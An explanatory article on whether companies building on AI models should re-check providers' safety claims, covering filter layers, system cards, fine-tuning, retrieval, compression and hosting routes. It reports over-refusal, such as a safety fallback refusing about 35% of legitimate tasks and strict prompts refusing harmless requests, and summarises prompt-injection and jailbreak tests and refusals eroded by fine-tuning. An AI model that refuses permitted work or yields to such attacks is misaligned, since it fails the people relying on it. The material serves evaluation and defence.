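# Should companies that build on AI models re-check the safety claims of the model's provider?

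## Who supplies the safety layers in an AI product, and what do they claim?

Most products that use a large language model come from companies that did not train it. A clinic or a software start-up rents a model through a programming interface (an API), or downloads one with published weights, and builds an application around it. The provider is the company that trains the model or offers it through an API, and the deployer is the company that builds or runs the application.

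Providers publish safety claims, which are statements about how safely their models behave, such as refusal rates, lists of blocked topics and accounts of outside testing. A deployer can accept a claim or re-verify it, which means running its own test of the claim in its own application, before or after launch. Re-verification takes time and skill, but if a deployer accepts a claim that turns out to be wrong, its users may be the first to find out. To choose sensibly, a deployer has to know which company supplies each safeguard and exactly what the provider has claimed.

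### One message through a clinic's assistant

A clinic might give its patients a chat assistant, built on a commercial model, for booking appointments and describing symptoms. A patient might write that she has felt dizzy since starting new tablets and wants an appointment before Thursday.

The app attaches the deployer's instructions (move appointments, do not diagnose, send emergencies to the phone line) and perhaps her calendar. The deployer's own checks come next, such as a length limit and a rule that displays the emergency number when a message mentions chest pain. The request then goes through a cloud host. If the assistant also runs commands or opens files on a computer, the operating system adds a layer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, describes how the coding agent on a Mac runs its commands inside a sandbox enforced by Apple's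 built-in Seatbelt feature. By default, those commands cannot access the network or edit files outside the current project. An operating-system update could change that layer without the deployer changing its own code.

The provider runs the message through a filter, a separate program, often a classifier, that blocks or redirects requests or answers. OpenAI's developer documentation describes checks, introduced with GPT-5, that currently target suspicious biology and chemistry. The company may delay an answer while it runs further checks, and it returns no text if the request fails them. After a high-confidence violation, it blocks the user's identifier, a code that the deployer attaches to each person's requests, and it cannot currently unblock one. If an organisation keeps crossing the thresholds, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access, so the filter that protects the clinic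 could also take down its service.

Anthropic took a different approach with its model Claude Fable 5. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on this one's answers), and a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. This fallback can also catch harmless work. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, the evaluators behind one test of long tasks reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Anthropic has since said it is tuning the classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. A question about dizziness and tablets probably wouldn't trigger them, but the clinic could only find out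 by trying.

The request finally reaches the model, which the provider has trained to decline some requests. The filters are separate from the model. Anthropic, for example, sells one model in two configurations: Fable 5 has extra safeguards against high-risk biology and cybersecurity work, and Mythos 5, which is for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. The model's answer then passes through any output filters the provider and deployer run before the app displays it.

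| Layer | Who controls it | What the deployer can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App and its instructions | Deployer | Everything |
| Deployer's own checks | Deployer | Everything, if it keeps logs |
| Operating system or cloud host | System maker or host, with some options for the deployer | Settings and documentation |
| Provider's filter | Provider, with some adjustable settings | Errors, delays and notices, seldom the criteria |
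| Model | Provider | Answers, plus the weights if the provider publishes them |

A downloadable model may come without the provider's filter. Meta offers separate protective programs for its Llama 4 models, including Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, an entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, says developers should deploy these with the model. If the clinic skips that step, it will lack a safety layer it may think it has.

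The right-hand column of the table matters because faults can arise between layers. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. They describe a hypothetical workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to a crisis. The employee was only stressed, but the exchange ends in a formal report. No component has to malfunction for this to happen, and nobody who tested one component alone would have found the problem.

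### Four kinds of safety claim

Providers' claims differ a lot in how much a deployer can do with them.

A **measured rate** looks like the most precise kind of claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains dozens, including one for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent follows them. The testing company Gray Swan evaluated Astra on 1,810 such attacks, and OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

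The 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a success chance of about 0.6% per attempt would produce this figure (1 − 0.9941¹⁵ ≈ 0.085). The figure would also be 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, and an attacker who found one of the weak scenarios would then succeed on the first try. OpenAI's chart also plots the chance of success within one attempt and within ten, which helps to tell these cases apart, but a deployer who copies only the 8.5% leaves out that information.

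Test conditions also vary within the same document. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests (attempts to talk the model out of its refusals) on the model without the production safeguards, Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled, and the tests for users under 18 had the age protections in place. OpenAI writes of its benchmark of difficult conversations that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". A rate is therefore testable only if it comes with the model version, the set of cases, the number of attempts, the definition of failure and the safety layers that were switched on. It also helps to check the date. On September 22, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench because of a misconfiguration. HealthBench tests health answers, so a clinic would look up those scores first.

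A **documented setting** is a statement that the system blocks some category of content. Google lets developers who use its Gemini models adjust filters by category. Mintlify's *Safety settings* shows code in which the developer names a category, such as dangerous content, and a threshold, such as BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE or BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH. Settings are the easiest claims to try out because the deployer can send a request and see whether the system blocks it. But "blocks dangerous content" is neither true nor false until someone defines the category and the share of it that the filter should catch. Anthropic is more specific about its Claude Opus 5 model, whose safeguards allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same searches in compiled programs. A tester can write fifty requests of each kind and count how many are blocked.

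A **statement about process** tells the reader what the provider did, such as hiring outside experts. OpenAI reports "internal and external jailbreak testing" for Astra. It is more specific about GPT-5.3-Codex, saying that the security lab Irregular and the evaluation group Apollo Research each examined "a near-final, representative version". OpenAI itself judged how close that version was to the one on sale. Irregular also measured how well the model could attack computer systems with the approval steps and the sandbox deliberately bypassed, and the model succeeded on 86% of the network-attack challenges, on average. This result is useful, but it shows what the model can do without those restraints, and a reader who sees "tested by outside experts" might easily take it for a test of the safeguards. A deployer can't rerun the process, but it can ask who tested which version, with what access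 and which layers active, and whether it may read the findings. If the answers are not available, I would give the statement little weight.

A **promise about future behaviour** covers what the provider will do after the deployer has signed up. Developers care most about version stability. A model name may be an alias, whose target the provider can change, or a pinned version, a dated name that the provider intends to keep fixed. But the answer a patient receives comes from the whole served system: the weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings and hosting route. A testable promise of stability would state which parts stay fixed, for how long, and how much notice the provider will give before a change. OpenAI instead reserves the right to change its filter's enforcement criteria, which "may change based on evolving real-world usage or new model releases".

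Some promises are open to a test straight away. Anthropic said of the Fable 5 fallback that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". The evaluators in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* found the switch to the other model in a separate log event and not in the response. Both can be true. But a clinic whose app displays only the response would leave its patients uninformed, and it would learn this from a single flagged request. (Anthropic had also kept some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible at first, and apologised for it in a statement that thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes.)

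### What providers tell developers to test

Providers do not ask deployers to rely on these claims alone. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to consider whether the model fits their purpose and to "red-team" their application (attack it on purpose), using both representative inputs and inputs from people trying to break it. It also recommends that a person review outputs before use wherever possible, and calls this especially critical in high-stakes domains. A symptom assistant that answers patients directly has no such reviewer, so the clinic would be departing from this advice in a high-stakes domain.

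Google's *Safety guidance* states more bluntly who is responsible: "as the application owner, you are responsible for knowing your users". Google wants developers to set minimum acceptable safety levels before they test, so that the results cannot influence those levels. It warns against relying too heavily on off-the-shelf test sets and suggests that developers may want to focus on worst-case rather than average performance. It calls for more effort when the stakes are higher, as with a tool that drafts contracts for law firms compared with a haiku generator, but adds that the haiku generator may attract a wider public and so more hostile or accidentally harmful inputs. Separate Google documentation explains that a developer's own test set resembles the application's real use more closely than regular benchmarks do.

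Meta's model card for Llama 4, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing*, gives the same instruction: before deployment, developers "should perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications". The card is unusually exact about the limits of Meta's own testing. NVIDIA's copy, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, says that Meta tested image understanding with up to five input images, and that developers who use more must do additional testing themselves. If the clinic lets patients upload eight photographs of a rash, it can tell from the card alone that it is outside the tested range.

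OpenAI has noted similar limits for years, though less prominently. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) notes that the risks it describes are "focused on the experience in the ChatGPT interface". More than 100 outside testers had worked on the model, first through an internal tool and finally through the iPhone app, but outside testing of the API, which a deployer would use, was still under way at publication. Similarly, for the Astra card, OpenAI measured how often the model misleads users when it runs without the standard developer prompt that all of OpenAI's own products include to prevent this. A clinic that builds on the API writes its own prompt and should not assume that OpenAI's is included.

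I think the advice to developers to test their own applications is right, because OpenAI and Google do not know the clinic's patients, its instructions or its booking system. Providers also have an obvious interest in making developers responsible for testing, whatever their contracts disclaim. But the advice is vague. Neither company's general guidance gives a number of test cases or a pass mark, and both focus mainly on testing the application, with little about how to confirm the provider's published figures.

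### Three depths of checking

The shallowest check is reading the evidence. Someone at the clinic opens the system card, finds the results on self-harm and health, and writes down the version and the conditions for each. This takes perhaps an afternoon. It can show that a claim does not cover the clinic's use, as with the eight photographs, but not that a claim is wrong.

Testing the claim is re-verification in the strict sense. The clinic runs its own cases through its own application, with its real instructions and every safety layer switched on. The cases include patients who mention an overdose in passing, patients who ask to double a dose, and ordinary questions about tablets that a filter should let through. The clinic compares the results with what the provider led it to expect and with a minimum it set beforehand. The results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test.

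The third option is to add an independent check at run time, which examines each live message or answer and can stop it. UC San Diego's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the university, describes a small version. Before a request reaches the main model, a separate model, gpt-oss-safeguard, classifies it against a policy that the developer has written in plain words. The university's sample policy catches requests for passwords and secret keys, and the clinic's could catch descriptions of an emergency. Such a check makes the clinic less dependent on the provider's claim, though it does not establish whether the claim is true. It also adds some delay, some false alarms and another component that needs testing. The check is less independent if both models come from the same company, as they would if a clinic that already runs on an OpenAI model added gpt-oss-safeguard, which is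 also from OpenAI.

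## Does a safety result for a model still hold inside an application?

A provider measures a refusal rate by running one model, with certain instructions, on a certain set of questions. The clinic then adds its own instructions, leaflets and booking system, and it may train the model further on past conversations with patients. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that some changes like these can move a refusal rate by tens of percentage points. The same change can severely weaken one model's refusals and barely affect another's, so a deployer can't just subtract a standard amount from the provider's figure. Most of this evidence comes from small models with published weights, and there is less of it for the large commercial models that many deployers rent.

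### Is safety a property of the model at all?

The best-known argument against carrying safety results over comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails people a link to a malicious page. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the output. A phishing email can match an honest reminder about a deadline word for word, because the harm is in the page behind the link.
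2. The model that writes the email does not have those facts, and a person with bad intentions can withhold them.
3. A model that cannot tell two requests apart has to treat them alike. It either helps the phisher or refuses to write ordinary emails.
4. So a safety question makes sense only once somebody has specified a context, and defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in email scanners for example.

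This argument is hard to fault for phishing. It is weaker when the output is harmful regardless of how it is used, or when the deployer supplies context. Narayanan and Kapoor name AI-generated child sexual abuse material as one exception of the first kind. As an example of the second, the clinic tells the model in its instructions that it is talking to patients about appointments. A general chatbot lacks that context, although a patient can still lie.

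Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures, such as accidents and prompt injection. They leave overreliance on flawed medical advice out of scope and say that studying models makes sense for that problem. The clinic is mainly worried about bad answers to honest patients, so the essay gives it less reason to distrust model-level results than the title suggests.

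Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. His view is strongest when the model lacks a dangerous ability altogether. A model that refuses to explain something dangerous may still have the knowledge, and a change in the application can bring it out, which can't happen if the model never learned it. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) makes a related distinction between limiting what a model can do and training it towards human values, and lists filtering the training data as one way to limit capabilities.

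But deployers can also add abilities to a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites work by Davidson and colleagues on cheap improvements made after training, most of which raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that measured performance varies a lot with prompts, tools, time and the user's skill. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore holds inside an application only if the deployer adds nothing that makes it possible.

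### Training the model further on harmless examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples of the deployer's task. By 2024 Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the examples contain nothing harmful. More recent studies measure the size of this effect and how much it varies.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the starkest figures. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 100 examples from a public collection of everyday instructions. Its rate of unsafe answers to harmful questions in a standard benchmark rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, a lighter training method that limits how much the model can change, the rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

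The training that produced the 75.4% figure also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop that a deployer would probably notice before launch. The Qwen2.5-7B result is more worrying because the model lost less than five points on MMLU while its unsafe answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

Guo and colleagues trace the collapse to the last stages of the model's computation, where the model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them. After the 100-example run, training on just ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero, which fits that explanation. They tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, in English, and leave open whether the largest models are as fragile.

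*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and training subject, all trained with LoRA, and averaged refusals over seven benchmarks. Refusals fell in 15 of the 16. Training on maths examples lowered refusals by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, and training on general instructions lowered them by 26 to 44. Training on code lowered them by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another. Even the mild result for maths may not generalise, because in *RefusalGuard* (2026) LoRA training on maths problems substantially weakened refusals in both models tested. The *SafeTune* figures come from single runs, and the team was presenting its own software for repairing this damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up changed the measured result by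 a surprising amount.

One case study by Seth and colleagues shows how a general benchmark can miss the relevant problem. They trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, which looks tolerable. But on hostile prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model refused only 8.3% of those prompts before fine-tuning and none afterward, so it was unfit for the job from the start. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 24 prompts, which is enough to detect a failure this large but too few to measure subtle ones.

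Medical fine-tuning has mixed effects on safety. Seth and colleagues trained a small clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), unsafe answers to high-risk medical questions rose from 20.7% to 26.9% in a fine-tuned Qwen model, while a medical version of Llama got only slightly worse. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which compares several medical models with their general counterparts, one family became consistently safer and three others became less safe. A clinic that fine-tunes a model should treat the provider's refusal figures as out of date until it has measured its own. Fine-tuning can also change the clinic's legal obligations.

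### Giving the model documents to read

Many applications search a collection of documents and paste the best matches into the request, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The clinic might do this with its leaflets. Trusted documents often make answers more accurate, and they ought to make them safer too.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study at the financial-data company Bloomberg, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A separate safety model judged the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave sharply more unsafe answers when they had the documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

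The obvious suspect is Wikipedia itself, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. An and colleagues therefore separated the results by whether the documents were safe:

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
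| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Sets of safe documents were so common that they accounted for 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. In the answers An and colleagues read, models sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose, and sometimes added information from outside the documents, despite an instruction to use only those. They suspect that a request to summarise sources looks different from the requests the model was trained to refuse. Gemma's good score is misleading because the model was poor at using documents and also refused 22% of harmless questions.

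In that comparison, the instructions changed along with the documents, so the documents may not explain the entire rise. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes more carefully. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

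All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 41.3% with the answer supplied, so a document can easily provide an ability the model lacks. Documents that were on topic but did not contain the answer had little or no harmful effect on the safety of three models, but made Phi-4 slightly less safe and Qwen2.5 clearly less safe. The models behaved most safely with random documents. Bloomberg's finding about safe documents therefore holds for some models but not others.

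The two studies also differ on whether models keep their safety ranking when given documents. An and colleagues found that the ranking mostly stayed the same. In the newer test, Phi-4 was safest with and without documents, but Qwen2.5 fell from third safest of the five models to least safe when it was given the answer or documents on the topic. Choosing the model with the best published record is sensible, but that record doesn't show whether the model will keep its rank once it is given documents.

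*RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out medical advice, so the clinic would have to test its own leaflets. A leaflet that warns about overdose may well contain information that the model is supposed to refuse to give.

### Instructions, languages and tools

Nearly every deployer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request. A natural way to make an assistant safer is to tell it there to be careful. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a test of this on 13 models, using the same questions with eight families of safety prompt at three levels of clarity.

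A refusal rate depends both on how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and on how readily it refuses requests in general. The analysis separates the two using signal detection theory. The usual measure of the first is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. If a stricter prompt raises those shares to 90% and 20%, the model refuses more often, but its d′ is still 2.12, so it is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

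The prompts mainly changed how readily models refused requests. They had smaller and less consistent effects on how well models told harmful requests from harmless ones, and clearer prompts increased refusals without reliably improving that judgement. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that read images, safety prompts gave limited and inconsistent gains, and one prompted model refused 43.7% of the harmless requests in one test set. A clinic that measures only harmful requests would see the benefit of a stricter prompt but not how often it refuses patients' harmless requests.

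Patients may also write in a language that the provider hardly tested. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that when the same harmful requests were translated, a Qwen3.5 model complied with 34.7% of them in Tamil and 29.5% in Malayalam, but only 15.6% in French and 16.9% in Chinese. The French and Chinese rates were close to the rate for the untranslated requests. A common explanation is that safety training contains far fewer examples in some languages than in others. The figures don't show how useful the Tamil answers would have been to someone with bad intentions, but a clinic with Tamil-speaking patients should not assume that a refusal rate measured in English applies to them.

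There is less evidence on tools. A tool lets the model act, for instance by cancelling an appointment, and a test that only counts refusals does not measure whether the model cancels the right one. Tools that fetch outside text also expose the model to prompt injection. Gray Swan's results for GPT-6 Astra cover a set of attack scenarios that may not resemble a clinic's booking system.

Search is the tool with the most relevant research. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite several studies in which AI agents became less safe once they could search. In one, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded that the loss depended little on the text the search returned. This is hard to reconcile with *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where the content of the documents mattered a lot. The set-up may explain the difference, since an agent that runs its own searches has a longer and more varied task than a model given a question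 and a few passages.

### Compressed weights and a different API

A company that runs a downloaded model often compresses it, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. A hosting company may do the same. Rounding the weights slightly alters the model's calculations, which can change whether it refuses a borderline request. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier findings that compression usually reduces safety but can also preserve or strengthen refusals.

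*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) is the closest test to the clinic's case. It measures how often five models refuse unethical medical requests at three levels of precision. Two models became substantially less safe when compressed to 4 bits. One of them appears to be Qwen2.5-7B, which had lost the least medical knowledge, dropping only 1.7% on an exam benchmark. Checking that a compressed model still answers correctly is therefore not enough to show that it still refuses unethical requests. Choice of model mattered more than compression, though, with refusal rates ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% even at full precision.

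A stable average can also hide changes in which requests a model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) covers a different kind of compression, which shrinks the model's running memory of the conversation but leaves its weights alone. Mixtral-8x7B refused 37.5% of 320 harmful requests before compression and 38.4% at 4 bits, a rise from 120 refusals to 123. But it answered 19 of the requests it had originally refused (15.8%) and refused 22 that it had not refused before. At 2 bits, the models answered between half and 96% of the requests they had originally refused. To catch these changes, a deployer has to compare answers request by request.

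Even the interface an application uses to send requests to a model can change the model's behavior. OpenAI offers many of its models through two interfaces, the older Chat Completions API and the newer Responses API. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes an OpenAI model that safety researchers trained to write ungrammatically soon after the newer interface came out. Almost 90% of the model's answers contained grammatical errors when the researchers used the older interface, but only 10% did when they used the newer one. The training had at first seemed to have failed. The researchers guess that the two interfaces label the text differently before the model reads it, and that the model had learned to associate ungrammatical writing with the old labels.

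The most extreme case the researchers found concerned grammar. Models they had trained into broader bad behaviour showed no clear overall difference between the interfaces, only differences on particular prompts. The researchers suspected that the problem was limited to fine-tuned models, but a commenter reported a similar mismatch in an ordinary one. Running a safety test through the interface the product will use takes little effort.

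### Effects that build up across components

Most of these experiments change one thing at a time, but a real application changes several at once. Neumann and Singh, whose workplace chatbot turned ordinary stress into a formal report, call this build-up of changes a cascade. Each component alters what the next one receives, and the changes can amplify, dampen or cancel one another.

They describe it as both a component cascade and a stakeholder cascade. The component cascade concerns the technical parts. Retrieval adds information, a system prompt changes how the model handles it, a stored user profile adds personal context, a filter removes some content, and a formatting rule decides how the rest appears. The stakeholder cascade concerns the companies behind those parts, each of which can change its own part without knowing how the change affects later ones.

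Cascades are hard to test partly because each company sees only its own components. Removing one component also changes how the others behave, and the sequence of components can differ between requests because one component's result can decide which runs next. Tests of the finished application can catch a bad outcome but often can't show which combination of components caused it, so Neumann and Singh also want audits of how the components interact.

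Their paper is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how common harmful cascades are. The retrieval studies do provide a measured example. Llama-3-8B gave almost no unsafe answers alone, and most of the Wikipedia passages were harmless, yet together they produced unsafe answers that testing either one separately would not have predicted. This gives deployers a reason to test the assembled application first and examine its parts separately only when something goes wrong.

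### What hospitals found when they checked a sepsis predictor

In one well-documented case from medicine, customers checked a vendor's figures. Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives.

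In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on records from the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, with sepsis in 2,552 stays. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

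The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) at the alert level the team examined, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the two sets of figures differed. Epic counted any case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing varies between hospitals and departments. It also dated the onset from the moment a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but that doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to the one federal agencies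 use and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

The evidence on the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is more favourable to the company. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's claim. All four systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study does not show how well it performs without that tuning.

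Each hospital could still learn from its own data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score at that point. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

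A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version of the sepsis model over 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately.

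### How far the sepsis case bears on language models

The Epic studies measure the accuracy of a model that outputs one number. They don't show whether a chatbot's refusals survive fine-tuning or added documents, and their 67% miss rate can't be applied to a language model. They do show that a vendor's honestly reported figure can mislead because the vendor defined success differently or tested on different people. Results for language models also depend on how success is defined. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, reports that conclusions varied substantially with the benchmark and with the model that judged the answers. Seth and colleagues found that one medically fine-tuned Llama refused 79.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another.

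In one respect, language models are harder to check than models that predict sepsis. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis and can score every prediction, but a clinic that uses a language model may never hear what a patient did after a bad answer. This also makes it hard to say how much harm the effects seen in the laboratory cause in practice. Williams and colleagues looked for verifiable cases in which a company's changes to someone else's model had led to concrete harm, and called them "surprisingly scarce". They note that one reason may be the difficulty of proving that a particular modification caused a particular harm.

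## Is the system that was tested the one that answers your users?

A clinic that has tested its assistant will rely on the result for months, so it needs some evidence that the system it tested is still the one answering its patients. An unchanged model name is weak evidence. Stronger evidence exists, but much of it is available only for models with published weights, and most of it covers only the model, not the filters around it.

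### What a model name leaves open

Any company with enough hardware can host a model whose weights are public, and each host decides how to run it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists choices that honest hosts make, usually without documenting them. Hosts set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They may also penalize repeated words, add a default system prompt or run the model at lower numerical precision. The team had earlier found that even one model's own developer penalized repeated words on its endpoint (the address to which an application sends its requests).

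Customers can detect text that a host has secretly added to their requests by counting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hosts charge by the token and report how many each request contained, so a number higher than the customer's own count means the host has added text. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 75 endpoints at OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. On 44% of them, the count did not fit the model's official template. Some of these hosts were adding hidden system prompts, though on several endpoints the surplus was about one token.

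Differences between hosts have already undermined published research. In 2026, the researcher Arun Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results on the readability of models' written reasoning, and that some of his paper's conclusions therefore lacked good evidence.

### Two routes to one Gemini model

Closed models have fewer hosts, but a customer can still reach the same model through the provider, a cloud platform or a reseller. In June 2026 a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, at the same time and under the same model name. Eleven other language models judged the answers. By their median verdict, 57% of the answers through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% of those directly from Google.

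A second run three days later produced a similar gap. When the researcher sent both halves of the test to OpenRouter, the gap disappeared (19 of 100 and 16 of 83), so the method had not caused it. The two routes differed little on the most extreme requests, so a deployer that tested only those would have concluded that the routes were equally safe. Of 14 requests about things like explosives and poisoning, OpenRouter's route accepted two and Google's accepted one. Of the other 85, which included fraud and hacking, OpenRouter's accepted 55 and Google's accepted five.

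Requests sent to the same dated version of a model got different results depending on the route and the date. OpenRouter lets customers choose between two routes that it labels as Google's Vertex and AI Studio services. Both reported the same version, dated February 19, 2026, but on June 23 the Vertex route accepted 27 of 100 harmful requests and the AI Studio route accepted 2 of 99. Acceptance also fell over time. When OpenRouter chose the route, the model accepted 57% of the requests on June 11 and 14, 35% and 39% in two runs on June 19, and 19% on June 23. Changes in how often OpenRouter used each route probably can't explain the whole fall, because by June 23 even the more permissive route accepted only 27%.

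All these figures except the judges' 57% and 12% come from an automatic count of answers that explicitly marked a request as accepted. The count misses harmful answers written as ordinary prose, which is how Google's own API usually replied. For that API, the count gave 6%, half the judges' figure. It is therefore much more certain that a large gap exists than exactly how large it is. Between the first two runs, 36 of the 100 individual decisions also flipped, although the total stayed at 57.

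The experiment has one author and covers one model name, one router and 100 requests, so it can't show how common such gaps are. Its rates depend on the researcher's set-up and don't measure how Gemini treats ordinary users. Different weights, settings or hidden instructions could each have produced the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that Google served two different models or misled anyone. The route labels are OpenRouter's own, and outsiders can't see what OpenRouter passes on to Google.

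The researcher ruled out Google's adjustable safety filters as an explanation, because switching them off barely changed the results on Google's own API, which accepted 3 of 100 requests without them and 4 of 80 with them. There was some sign of hidden instructions on Google's API, where 73% of refusals cited a "strict refusal" rule that the researcher had never sent. The rule appeared in about 11% of refusals on the route labelled AI Studio and in none on the one labelled Vertex. But the model may have made the rule up.

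### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted reference

Asking a model to identify itself is the simplest way to find out which one is answering, but it is unreliable. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, models usually gave only a family name and a developer. They answered questions about size or compression reliably less than 5% of the time, and a one-line system prompt was generally enough to make a model claim to be a different one.

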